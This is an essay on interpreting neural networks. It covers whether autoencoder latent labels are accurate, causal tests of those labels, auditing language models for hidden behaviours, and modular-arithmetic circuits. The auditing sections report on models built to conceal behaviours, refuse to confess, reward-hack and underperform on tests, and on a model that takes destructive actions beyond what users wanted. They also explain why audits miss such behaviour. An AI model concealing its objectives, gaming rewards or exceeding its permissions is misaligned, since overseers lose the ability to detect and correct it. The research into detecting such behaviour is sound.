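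To check whether a label says anything about the network, researchers have to remove neurons from a trained network. The Network Dissection group did this in 2018. According to Freiesleben, removing units had little effect on overall accuracy but lowered accuracy on particular classes by about 8 percent on average, and by 50 percent in one extreme case. He finds this unconvincing as evidence that the units represent concepts. But if the labels are right, the overall effect should be small, since removing an airplane detector should make the network worse only at recognizing airplanes. The average loss of 8 percent on particular classes is more relevant, and it is also small.

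He goes further and infers that removing all 37 of the units that Network Dissection linked to "airplane" in one network would probably make little difference to how well it detects airplanes. This doesn't follow if the units are redundant, because removing any one of them might then barely affect detection even though removing all of them would severely impair it. A test that removes one unit at a time can miss a concept that the network stores in several places, so a small effect is weaker evidence against a label than a large effect is for it.

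The same question applies to the latents of sparse autoencoders. Bricken and colleagues counted a decomposition as useful only if people can interpret both when a latent fires and how it affects later layers, and only if the two interpretations agree. They don't always agree. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* highlights Anthropic researchers' finding, reported in a 2024 footnote, that a latent's estimated contribution to the output predicted the effect of removing it much better than how strongly it fired. Labelers usually choose their examples by how strongly a latent fires, so they may be describing the cases where it affects the output least.

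Causal tests, like label scores, need a baseline. Korznikov and colleagues used an existing test in which researchers try to edit one fact without changing related facts. For a sentence about Paris, they replace some of the latent activations with those for Tokyo. The edit succeeds if the model's output now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language Parisians speak. The fully trained autoencoder scored about 0.72 and the soft-frozen one 0.73. Even with the decoder or the encoder completely frozen at random values, the scores were around 0.6. The test uses training to select which latents to swap from tens of thousands, so a suitable combination may exist even if no single latent means anything. The test therefore shows that a set of latents can control the output, but it doesn't check each latent's label.

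### Coffee and coffins

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* applies both of Freiesleben's conditions to individual latents. It uses a public collection of autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B, with about 32,000 latents for each of the model's 32 layers and labels written by OpenAI's o4-mini. In its best example, a layer 18 latent labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms", the label describes both when the latent fires and what it does. The latent fires on "coffee", "espresso", and the corresponding words in German and Japanese, but not on "quantum fluctuations". The unmodified model continued "My favorite drink is" with margaritas and mojitos, but wrote about coffee when the latent was turned up. Turning the latent down stopped the model from ending a sentence about the Swedish breakfast product grown in Brazil with Arabica coffee.

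A latent in layer 29 has the label "references to coffee". It fires on the token "coff", which also begins the word "coffin". The researchers gave the model a sentence about a funeral at which five people "lowered the", and the unmodified model wrote about a coffin. When they turned the latent strongly down, the model wrote "casket" instead. If the label were right, turning the latent down should have made no difference to a sentence about a funeral.

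A held-out test could easily miss the mistake, because people write about coffee far more often than about coffins. Suppose "coffin" appears in one in fifty of the snippets where the latent fires. A test with ten firing snippets would then include no coffins 82 percent of the time (0.98¹⁰), and the label would look perfect. The researchers found the problem by choosing an input on which "coffee" and "coff" lead to different predictions. One such input can reveal more about a label than thousands of ordinary sentences. Bricken and colleagues also wanted descriptions to hold on inputs constructed to test them.

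The latent in layer 29 does affect the output, in a way that someone who knows about "coff" could have predicted. So the causal test is evidence against the label, not against the idea that the network uses the latent. The label "words beginning with 'coff'" would fit the latent's activations and pass the causal test too. The researchers still regard this as a failure of the method, because its purpose was to find human concepts, not strings of letters. Under the nameability definition, whether this latent is a feature depends on whether the vocabulary V includes spellings. If it does, the "Stark" latent in the random network is a feature too. However, turning down "coff" changes what a trained model writes in a way that makes sense, which can't happen with "Stark" because a network with random weights produces no sensible text to change.

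Other latents in the study show the same mismatch. One labeled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" also fires on "exposure" in the photographic sense, and turning it down removed that word from a passage about cameras. One with a label about Morocco fires on "morsel" and "morals". Three latents in different layers share the label "references to coffee" but fire on different words and have different effects.

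Labels were also a poor guide to the differences between latents in the same layer. Layer 18 has five latents whose labels mention coffee or something close to it, including one for cafés and one for drinks such as wine and coffee. For each label, the researchers chose ten words that fitted it especially well. If the labels captured the differences, each set of words should have activated its own latent more than the other four. After the researchers rescaled the latents to make them comparable, only two of the five sets did so, compared with the one expected by chance.

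The study's failed attempts at steering are harder to interpret. The unmodified model completed "My favorite sport is" with baseball. Turning up a latent for tennis slightly changed the answer to soccer, and only a larger increase produced tennis. Turning up a latent labeled "references to pigeons and airborne topics" made the model name the American robin as an example of a bird, at every strength the researchers tried. In such cases, the label may be wrong, the network may use the latent for something related to the label, or any disturbance of that size might be enough to replace baseball with soccer. Adding random directions of the same length, as Ferrando and colleagues did for their image labels, would help rule out the last explanation.

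The researchers chose their examples to show that failures are easy to find, and they don't estimate how common failures are. Anyone adding a causal condition to the nameability definition would need that estimate, and would also have to decide how strongly to change a unit, on which prompts, and how much the output must change for the unit to count as a feature. One latent for the effects of coffee on health produced output about coffee at a strength of 5 and about tea at a strength of 6, so whether it meets the condition depends on the strength chosen.

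## Auditing a model with labelled features

In an alignment audit, auditors search for behaviour that a model's developers didn't intend or that the model conceals. They can do this without settling what a feature is, but they need a starting point, which a list of labelled latents can provide. The labels can mislead them, because a label may score well by luck or misdescribe what its latent does to the output. Whether labels are still useful depends on how auditors use them and what other tools they have.

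### What a name lets an auditor do

An autoencoder with 131,000 latents is too large for anyone to read through, but an auditor who worries about deception can search the labels for "lying", "concealment" and "pretending", then check which prompts activate the matching latents. The auditor can also start from a suspicious answer and read the labels of the latents that were active while the model wrote it. An unlabelled latent is no use for either purpose until someone studies its top-activating examples and, in effect, labels it.

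A label also lets a second auditor check a finding, such as the claim that a latent labelled "bypassing security" fires whenever the model edits its own permissions. Managers and regulators can follow the claim without knowing what an activation is. But they see only the label, not its score or the inputs that don't fit it. If an audit report used the original label for the "coff" latent, they would think the finding was related to coffee.

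Auditing a model with labelled features does not require every feature to have a name. Auditors who adopted the nameability definition would have an excuse to skip the unlabelled latents, which they understand least.

### An audit, step by step

To measure which tools help an auditor, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 models with known hidden behaviours. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 behaviours, such as constant flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They instilled each behaviour with either chats that demonstrate it or documents that describe it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. The auditor was an agent built on Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 4.5, and it could question the target model and use one additional tool.

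When that tool was a sparse autoencoder, the researchers ran the target model on 50 general prompts in advance and recorded its activations in layer 50. They used a public autoencoder for Llama to turn these into latents and kept the 50 most active at each token. Another language model judged whether the latents at each token shared a theme, and the researchers discarded tokens whose latents didn't, reasoning that these were probably noise. The agent could read the remaining labels, form a guess and question the target about it. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to narrow its findings to ten predictions. A run succeeded if a further language model judged that any of the ten matched the implanted behaviour.

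One of the models is sceptical of AI regulation when it discusses specific laws. The autoencoder's labels for this model mentioned AI governance, regulation and criticism of government systems. The agent followed them up with questions about AI policy until it found that the model was biased against regulation in this area in particular. The labels told the agent where to look, but its evidence was the model's own answers, so a wrong label would mostly have wasted its time. The table shows how often the agent found this behaviour in 16 attempts with each tool:

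| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs out of 16 |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 8 |
| Activation oracle (a model that describes activations in free text) | 14 |
| Prefilling, with prompts from a helper model | 15 |
| Text completion, with prompts from a helper model | 15 |

In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the target's answer. In text completion, the target continues raw text outside the chat format. Neither method requires access to activations.

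Sheshadri and colleagues picked this model to show a case where the autoencoder made a difference, so the increase from one success to eight is weak evidence of its usual effect. If the autoencoder were useless and the nine successes were scattered at random over the 32 runs, at least eight would fall in the runs with the autoencoder about 0.8 percent of the time. With 56 models to choose from, the chance of at least one such gap could be as high as a third. Luck is probably not the whole explanation, though, because the agent's questions followed from the labels.

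Overall, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs with chat alone, and the autoencoder gave little benefit on any type of model. The best three tools, which all used a helper model to write varied prompts, reached between 51.6 and 58.0 percent. The five tools that read or change activations helped on average with models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, raising success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. With the stronger training, the agent's success rate was 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points lower with these tools than with chat alone.

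The agent sometimes failed to use a good label. One target model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The autoencoder's labels for it included "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", which is close to the hidden behaviour. The agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and coding and never asked about test cases. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that coming up with the right hypothesis is much harder than checking it against evidence. They expect more capable agents to narrow this gap.

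People might also make better use of the same labels. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue and conceal an objective connected with reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training without doing what the score was meant to measure. They then asked four teams who didn't know the objective to find it, and three succeeded, as Sheshadri and colleagues recount. This shows that people can find a concealed objective, but four teams are too few to separate what labelled latents contributed from the teams' skill and their other methods. One technique from this work, having the model write the user's next message, needs no labels. It became one of the best tools in AuditBench once a helper model supplied the prompts.

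A game like this also works only once, because the players can't forget the answer. Anthropic researchers later replaced the teams with AI agents so they could repeat the exercise on the same model. AuditBench extends the idea to many models, but its targets may be unusually easy to audit, since narrow training of this kind changes a small and fairly readable part of a network. Its results also don't prove that auditors can do without activations. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another game in which access to outputs alone wasn't enough to find models that deliberately underperform on tests.

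### Labels in system cards

Anthropic uses labelled latents when it assesses its own models, and publishes the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, it says it experimented with activation oracles, autoencoder latents and attribution graphs (diagrams of how active latents influence each other and the output) as "practical tools for investigating model behavior".

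For a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, the autoencoder covered one layer about two-thirds of the way through the network, according to *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of Anthropic's methods. The labels it lists include "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Anthropic selected latents by gradient attribution, which in its simplest form estimates the contribution of latent i to an output y as

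contribution ≈ z_i × ∂y/∂z_i.

Here z_i is the latent's activation, and ∂y/∂z_i is how fast the output changes as that activation changes. A latent with an activation of 10 and a slope of 0.01 contributes 0.1, while one with an activation of 2 and a slope of 0.5 contributes 1. Choosing latents by this product avoids reporting one that fires strongly but has little effect on the output. The estimate can still be wrong because the slope may change as someone turns the latent down, so it can't replace a causal test.

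Anthropic draws a stronger conclusion in its card for Claude Mythos 5 (2026). The model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and Anthropic says its interpretability analyses indicate that the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive" as it takes them. If the evidence for such a claim is that a latent labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" fires during the action, it shows that the activations resemble those produced by text about guilt. The same latent might fire because the transcript reads like a story about someone misbehaving. For stronger evidence of awareness, an auditor could check that the latent doesn't fire during similar actions that the user has permitted, and that turning it down changes what the model does next. Even then, non-specialists will probably take Anthropic's word "aware" to mean more than the measurements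 can support.

### Known and unknown concepts

An auditor who already knows what to look for may not need an autoencoder. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, tested this on the task of detecting prompts from users who want help doing harm, including prompts disguised with jailbreaks (wordings designed to get past a model's refusals). They compared autoencoder latents with a linear probe, which uses labelled examples to learn a direction w and a constant b such that w·x + b is high when the activations x come from a harmful prompt and low otherwise.

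They used a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B and trained the probe on 4,046 prompts. They then tested it on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks the probe had never seen. The probe's AUROC was above 0.999, which is almost perfect. No single latent could fit even the training prompts well. A combination of about 20 latents did almost perfectly on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on the new ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap to the probe.

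Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite, because a probe limited to a few meaningful latents should have less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns in the training prompts. They suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the network's own concepts, that the autoencoder may have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed them, or that it may have learned the accidental patterns just as well.

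Their result is consistent with the nameability definition. People understand the phrase "harmful intent", and it fits the probe's direction almost perfectly, so that direction is nameable and counts as a feature. The assumption that an autoencoder's latents would include it was wrong. An auditor who searches only the labels of latents sees only the nameable units that one tool found, and can miss a direction that matters for safety and is easy to find by another method.

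Partly because of these results, the DeepMind team made basic research on autoencoders a lower priority. They still found latents useful for checking their data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to fire on question marks, which led them to notice that only the harmless set contained questions. They doubt they would have caught the mistake with probes alone. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, got similar results on such tasks with simple methods that don't need an autoencoder. Smith and colleagues describe one of these methods as looking at the text that most activates a linear probe. This amounts to labelling the probe's direction the same way as a latent.

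Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, think that in each of the failures, someone named a concept in advance and then used the autoencoder to detect it in text or to make a model express it. Kantamneni and colleagues, for instance, tested 113 such detection tasks, including whether a name belongs to a basketball player. A probe can use the original activations, which contain at least as much information as an autoencoder's reconstruction and usually more. And a language model that follows instructions well can simply be told to mention the Golden Gate Bridge.

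In the successes that Peng and colleagues cite, researchers were looking for the concept itself. One study asked what makes people click on news headlines. The researchers trained an autoencoder on representations of the headlines, selected the latents that best predicted clicks, and had a language model label them. Each label became a hypothesis, for example that headlines about a certain topic attract more readers. These hypotheses did better on statistical tests than those from other methods, and human raters found them more helpful. An unreliable latent is less of a problem here than in a detector, because researchers can mark the headlines that fit its label and test the hypothesis without using the latent.

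An audit can involve looking for a known concept or discovering an unknown one. An auditor who searches the labels for "deception" already knows the concept, and could probably do better with a probe if examples of deception are available. An auditor who reads the labels behind a strange answer doesn't know which concept to look for, and Peng and colleagues explicitly recommend autoencoders for this kind of auditing. The AuditBench results count against that recommendation, because the autoencoder helped very little even though the agents didn't know the hidden behaviour.

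The difference may be in how the researchers chose the latents. In the headline study, they could rank every latent by how well it predicted the number of clicks. In AuditBench, they kept the latents that were most active and shared a theme, and most of these presumably had nothing to do with the hidden behaviour. An auditor who has an earlier version of the model could rank latents by how much they differ between the two versions. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a study in which an agent compared activations before and after training and identified the subject of that training much more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. Researchers haven't yet shown that labels would add as much to an audit when no earlier version exists.

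### Asking for a description

A newer group of tools lets an auditor ask a question about an activation instead of looking up labels. LatentQA fine-tunes a language model to put activations into words. Natural-language autoencoders pair a model that describes an activation with one that tries to rebuild the activation from the description, so omissions measurably worsen the reconstruction. An activation oracle is a copy of the model under study, trained further to answer questions in ordinary English about an activation taken from that model and fed into the oracle's first layer. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) reports that oracles trained on a variety of tasks also work in situations unlike their training, and that they match or beat the best interpretability methods on auditing benchmarks.

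*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) shows how to put one specific question to an oracle. The researchers wanted to know whether a model represented its situation as a test or as real use. They took activations from a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the network and asked the oracle whether the model believed it was "in evaluation or in deployment". They compared the scores the oracle gave to the two words as its next token. Because an oracle might favour whichever option comes last, they asked the question in both orders and averaged the results:

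s = ½ [(e₁ − d₁) + (e₂ − d₂)].

Here e and d are the oracle's scores for "evaluation" and "deployment", and the subscripts indicate the order of the options. Suppose the activation supports "evaluation" by 0.8 and the oracle adds 1.1 to the last option. With "deployment" last, the difference is 0.8 − 1.1 = −0.3, which wrongly favours "deployment". With "evaluation" last, it is 0.8 + 1.1 = 1.9. Averaging the two differences cancels the effect of order and gives 0.8.

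A question like this is much more precise than a search through labels, which may not include one for "being tested". The oracle can use any words the language model can, and it can describe a combination of latents that has no label of its own. But an oracle describes a whole activation without identifying a unit within it, so its answer can't establish that the network has a feature for being tested, even under the nameability definition. The answer is also harder to verify than a latent's label, which an auditor can test on thousands of other inputs. An oracle writes a new description each time, and if a question has two possible answers, it gives one of them whether or not the model represents either.

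*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) lists hallucination and vagueness among the main problems with current oracles. It also describes text inversion, a problem with evaluating oracles. An activation carries a lot of information about the text that produced it, so an oracle might reconstruct the text and answer from that. If the text is a question about explosives, the oracle could report that the model is considering a dangerous request, which anyone could tell from reading the prompt. An auditor needs the oracle to reveal something that isn't in the text. Bauer and colleagues changed the training data, gave the oracle activations from more layers and altered how it receives them. They call the gains in ability marginal but found the new oracles much more convenient to use.

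In AuditBench, oracles were among the strongest tools that use activations, and they beat plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. They did less well in a later test, *Would this change your answer?* (2026), for which Karvonen and three colleagues collected puzzling behaviours of language models and measured how edits to the prompt affected them. In one case, renaming a function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" changed how often a model misstated the function's range. The researchers turned each edit into a claim that it would change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out the cases in between. The false claims are hard to spot because each was a hypothesis that the investigator had thought worth testing.

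This test scores explanations by measuring whether they help someone tell true claims from false ones, so plausibility alone isn't enough. Barez and colleagues cite the study for its finding that activation oracles gave interpretability agents no clear gain. The study's four authors had all worked on the original activation oracles, so they had no obvious reason to want that result. The result doesn't contradict the claim that oracles match or beat other interpretability methods, since those methods might give an agent no clear gain either. It also concerns behaviours that an agent can study by editing prompts and observing the effects. An oracle would be more useful for a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test, but the AuditBench results for models trained most strongly against confessing aren't encouraging on that point.

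### What it means to find nothing

Audits often find nothing. For example, in its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports "no new concerning alignment properties". The value of such a finding depends on how likely the audit was to detect a problem if one existed.

Suppose a hidden behaviour depends on two latents, and a keyword search finds each of them with probability 0.6. If the two labels fail independently, the search misses both with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. But the failures may well be correlated, because a labeler that makes one latent sound more innocent than it is will likely do the same to the other. If the labels always succeed or fail together, the search misses both with probability 0.4.

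This assumes that both latents are in the list the auditor searches. Let c be the probability that they are, p the probability of catching each one, and k the number of latents involved. With independent labels, the chance of missing the behaviour is

1 − c[1 − (1 − p)^k].

Barez and colleagues give the hypothetical example of an analysis that covers 30 percent of a model's computation and finds no deception. If we take c to be 0.3, the search misses the behaviour 1 − 0.3 × 0.84 = 74.8 percent of the time. Better labels can't bring this below 70 percent. The table shows what an auditor should conclude after finding nothing, assuming a 10 percent chance of the hidden behaviour beforehand and no false alarms:

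| Assumptions | Chance of missing the behaviour | Chance it is present after the search |
|---|---|---|
| Both latents in the list, labels independent | 16% | 1.7% |
| Both latents in the list, labels fail together | 40% | 4.3% |
| 30% chance that both are in the list, labels independent | 74.8% | 7.7% |

In the last case, the search barely changes the chance of a hidden behaviour. The probabilities in this example are made up, but benchmarks with implanted behaviours can provide real ones. On the hardest models in AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 22.2 percent. If an auditor with that success rate reported no problem, the chance of a hidden behaviour would fall only from 10 to about 8 percent.

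A latent's label may also sound harmless. Barez and colleagues describe a safety team that examines the 1,000 latents most relevant to malicious properties, finds none that contribute to deception, and concludes that the model has become safer. The team never looked at latents with innocent labels, some of which may influence the deceptive behaviour. Similarly, a search for "cheating" or "deception" would have missed the phrase about input and output formats in AuditBench's programming label, although it was the best clue available. An accurate label may not contain the word an auditor would search for, because it describes when a latent fires, and the harm may lie in what the model does next.

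Then there is everything the autoencoder leaves out. The difference between the activations x and the reconstruction x̂ has no latents and therefore no labels. Researchers usually report its size as a share of the variance,

share left out = Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²,

where x̄ is the average activation and the sums run over many tokens. The share was about 29 percent in the artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues. A small share isn't necessarily reassuring. If an autoencoder leaves out 10 percent of the variance and a hidden objective accounts for half a percent, the objective could be missing altogether.

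Smith and colleagues also measured how much worse a probe for harmful intent performs when it works from x̂ instead of x, which is more useful to an auditor. The drop was 0.0018 on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.048, about 27 times as much, on the new datasets and jailbreaks. Training the autoencoder further on chat data reduced the latter to 0.039. An auditor who checks the reconstruction only on ordinary prompts may therefore badly underestimate what it loses on unusual ones, which are often the reason for the audit.

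The proportion of latents with good labels can be misleading too. Smith and colleagues point out that an autoencoder could have a huge number of easily labelled latents for specific word pairs, and a few unlabelable ones that account for nearly everything the autoencoder does. Suppose 130,800 of 131,000 latents have good labels and each fires on one token in 10,000, while the other 200 each fire on one token in ten. On average, about 13 labelled latents and 20 unlabelled ones are active at any token. An auditor could truthfully report that 99.8 percent of latents have good labels, even though about 60 percent of those active at a typical token do not. Smith and colleagues recommend weighting label scores by how often each latent fires, which would expose the problem.

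Even with complete labels and a perfect reconstruction, an autoencoder might compute the same activations differently from the network. Barez and colleagues therefore warn that a mechanism missing from this kind of substitute model may still exist in the original. They want every report to state what fraction of the behaviours, latents or computations it examined, and with which tools, and to claim no more than that supports. For a keyword search, that would mean listing the layers, the prompts, the search terms, the share of activity that had a label, and the share of variance the autoencoder left out. "We found no deception latents" would become something like "none of the 40 latents in layer 50 whose labels matched our 12 search terms affected the model's answers to these 500 prompts".

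## Handling computation that existing words do not describe

A unit that follows a definite pattern can still end up without a good label, for different reasons:

| Why there is no label | Example | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| No short word exists, but a long description would do | A unit that fires on patches of grass near animals | A longer label |
| Specialists have the words, but the labeler doesn't | A unit that follows a gene segment | A different labeler or vocabulary |
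| People could learn the concept but haven't | A chess pattern that only a machine has used | Teaching |
| People can't grasp the concept at all | Nobody has confirmed one | Nothing |

A low label score doesn't distinguish any of these cases from a jumble, just as it didn't for the protein latents. If names must come from a fixed vocabulary of short labels, the nameability definition excludes all of these cases. If the definition requires only that someone *could* name the unit, only the last row contains counterexamples.

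Longer labels are the easiest remedy, but a labeler who can keep adding exceptions ends up listing the inputs that activate the unit. Such a list fits perfectly but doesn't explain what the unit computes. The definition therefore needs a maximum label length as well as a threshold for how well the label fits.

### A network that adds on a circle

The best-understood example of a missing specialist word comes from a network that does arithmetic. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113, which means subtracting 113 if the sum is 113 or more. For example, 50 + 70 = 120, so the answer is 7. They trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it eventually got nearly all the others right.

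The network represents each number as a point on a circle. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/113. The number a becomes the pair cos(wa) and sin(wa), which are the coordinates of a point k·a/113 of a turn from the start. With k = 14, the number 50 lands at 700/113 of a turn, or six full turns plus 22/113. The number 70 lands at 76/113. Adding the two angles gives 98/113 of a turn. The number 7, which is 50 + 70 − 113, lands at the same point, since 14 × 7 = 98. Subtracting 113 from a sum doesn't change its position because it removes only whole turns.

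The network never handles the angles themselves, only their sines and cosines, so it has to combine those:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).

The network then gives each possible answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a+b−c)), which is highest when c is the right answer. A single frequency barely separates the right answer from some wrong ones. With k = 14, the right answer in the example, 7, scores 1, but 15 scores 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five counted equally, 7 would score 5 and 15 would score 1.4.

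Now suppose a labeler meets the direction whose activation is cos(2π·14a/113), without knowing any of this. Among the small numbers, it peaks at 0, 8, 16 and 24, so the labeler may well write "multiples of eight". But the peaks are really 113/14 = 8.07 apart, and they slowly drift. At 96, which is a multiple of eight, the activation is 0.79, and at 97 it is 0.99. We can score some labels over all 113 numbers by the correlation between their predictions and the activations, if the predictions for the first two take one value where the label fits and a lower one elsewhere:

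| Label | Numbers it fits | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| "Multiples of eight" | 15 | 0.50 |
| "Multiples of eight, and numbers one above them" | 29 | 0.74 |
| "A wave that completes 14 cycles in 113 numbers" | Gives a value for every number | 1.00 |

The middle label is the most misleading. It picks out exactly the 29 numbers on which the direction fires most strongly, so it would score perfectly on a test that checked only whether the direction fires above about 0.7. Yet nobody could learn from it that the network is adding angles. Mathematicians have been able to describe such a wave exactly for centuries, but a list of top-activating numbers doesn't suggest that description. Nanda and colleagues found the waves by applying a Fourier transform, which splits any sequence into waves, to the network's weights.

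The example also shows a difficulty with labeling units one at a time. Any mixture of the cosine and sine directions is another direction, and its activation is the same wave shifted along. One such mixture peaks at 3, 11, 19 and 27, so it would get the label "three more than a multiple of eight", which is as justified as the first label. The circle is the natural thing to name, but locating a point on it takes two numbers, and the definition only considers units whose value is a single number.

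Nanda and colleagues had much better evidence for their description than a label score. When they removed any one of the five frequencies from the output, the network's error rose considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the five cut the error measure by 70 percent. They also found a sixth frequency in the weights that represent the input numbers. A direction at that frequency can be named as exactly as the others, but it hardly affects the answer because the later parts of the network make little use of it.

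The paper describes the work as requiring a lot of manual effort on a small network with a single task. Even for this network, the account is incomplete. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely follow a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency, and the other 79 don't.

### Three accounts of one multiplication

The identities require the network to multiply cos(wa) by cos(wb), but its neurons can only take weighted sums and replace negative numbers with zero. Researchers have given three explanations of how it does this.

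Nanda and colleagues checked the neurons' output on every possible pair of inputs and found that the products were there. This showed what the layer computes without explaining how. One of them later guessed that the network uses the identity

xy = (x+y)²/4 − (x−y)²/4,

with each squared term built from straight-line pieces. That would work, since a sum of a few neurons can approximate a parabola.

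The guess turned out to be wrong. A later paper, *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, found that the neurons together approximate an integral, the area under a curve, with each neuron supplying one thin strip. The idea is easiest to see for neurons that each receive the two input waves shifted by an angle φ, with a different φ for each neuron:

cos(wa − φ) + cos(wb − φ) = 2 cos(w(a−b)/2) · cos(w(a+b)/2 − φ).

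The neuron replaces negative values with zero, and the next layer weights the result by cos(2φ). If the angles φ are spread evenly round the circle, adding up the neurons approximates

∫ ReLU(cos(w(a+b)/2 − φ)) cos(2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(w(a+b)),

where φ runs over a full turn. This is the cosine of the sum that the network needs. The factor with a − b changes its size but not its sign.

Throughout these revisions, the directions that carry cos(w(a+b)) kept the same, correct label, while the account of the neurons changed. Researchers can therefore know exactly what a unit represents and still be wrong about how the network computes it. A single neuron has an exact mathematical description, but it serves as one strip of an area, which would be hard to guess from its activations alone.

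### When the right description looks like noise

Different networks can also solve the same problem differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that on modular addition, simple one-layer networks use every available frequency (56 for 113 numbers), while one-layer transformers use far fewer, and that changing the training settings can produce a different mechanism. Still, the vocabulary of waves has also been useful for describing other kinds of networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found periodic features, combined by the same trigonometric identities, in an image generator that does modular addition with pictures.

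This vocabulary seemed to fail for modular multiplication. Networks learned to multiply, but a Fourier transform of their weights showed many frequencies and no clear structure, and earlier findings suggested a different, less interpretable algorithm. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), the weights looked unstructured because the transform used was the one suited to addition.

In multiplication modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3 once we subtract sevens: 3⁰ = 1, 3¹ = 3, 3² = 2, 3³ = 6, 3⁴ = 4 and 3⁵ = 5. To multiply 4 by 5, we add their exponents, 4 and 5, to get 9, subtract 6 to get 3, and look up 3³ = 6. Multiplying directly gives the same answer, since 4 × 5 = 20 = 14 + 6. The exponent is called the discrete logarithm, and it turns multiplication into addition on a circle of six points.

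For example, a unit that follows one wave around that circle has activations of 1, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −1 on the numbers 1 to 6 in their usual order, with no obvious pattern. In the order 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, the activations are 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5 and 0.5, which form a single smooth wave. *The Discrete-Log Clock* reports that with the corresponding transform, only a few frequencies remain in the weights that represent the inputs, and the neurons fall into groups by frequency.

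The transform comes from number theory and follows from the task. The researchers did not fit it to the network, so the result can't be dismissed on the grounds that some transform can make anything look tidy. The example shows that a failed search does not prove a network lacks structure. Specialists using a sophisticated tool found none here, and a competent labeler could easily have recorded the network's units as having no description.

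### Concepts people could learn

Mathematicians already knew about waves and discrete logarithms, but in games where machines outplay everyone, a network may have concepts that no specialist has yet. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) mention the 37th move of AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which surprised top players. They suspect that the move came from a general concept that people do not yet understand.

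In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract such concepts from AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself. They looked for directions in its activations that separate the line of play it chose from lines it considered and rejected. They kept a direction only if it was novel compared with human games and teachable, meaning that a weaker version of AlphaZero improved after training on examples of it. Four grandmasters then tried to find the best move in positions that illustrate the concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in similar positions, and tried again with new positions. Hewitt and colleagues report that the researchers taught the concepts to all four.

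The grandmasters learned from examples, not from definitions, so they had no word for what they had learned. They could still apply the pattern to a new position, which is what a label is supposed to make possible. This is awkward for a definition of features that requires a label, because there was no label to score.

The evidence is limited, though. All four players had won a world title of some kind, so the result is weak evidence of what most people could learn. The study had no comparison group, so practice with this kind of puzzle might explain some of the improvement. A player could also find AlphaZero's move by calculating further ahead, without grasping any concept.

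### Coining words

Hewitt and colleagues start from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently. They picture human concepts (H) and machine concepts (M) as two overlapping sets, each containing some concepts the other lacks. Even in the overlap, they expect careful inspection to reveal differences, so a machine's concept of sentiment or good code won't quite match ours. They propose coining new words for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that people want to teach machines.

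A new word guards against wishful thinking. When researchers call a neuron a "sentiment neuron", readers assume that it tracks what they mean by sentiment. Calling it sentiment_M reminds them that they still have to find out where it differs from their own concept. People can also combine words, and the words that stay in use tend to be general enough to be needed and specific enough to be informative.

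Their experiments show one way of coining a word. They add it to a language model's vocabulary and train only its embedding. The training data consist of requests that contain the word, each with a preferred and a rejected response. Everything else in the model stays fixed, so it behaves exactly as before when nobody uses the word. They tried this on Gemma with three new words:

| New word | What the preferred responses had in common | Without the word | With the word |
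|---|---|---|---|
| ensure_H | They met a requested length, such as 600 to 1,000 words | The model never met the requirement | It met it much more often |
| diverse_H | They differed from earlier responses | Guessing a number from 1 to 9, the model found the right one about 20 percent of the time, even after 100 guesses | It found it much more often |
| good_M | The model itself had scored them highly | No figure given | Average self-score of 3.8 when asked for "extremely good_M" responses, and 3.2 for "extremely not good_M" |

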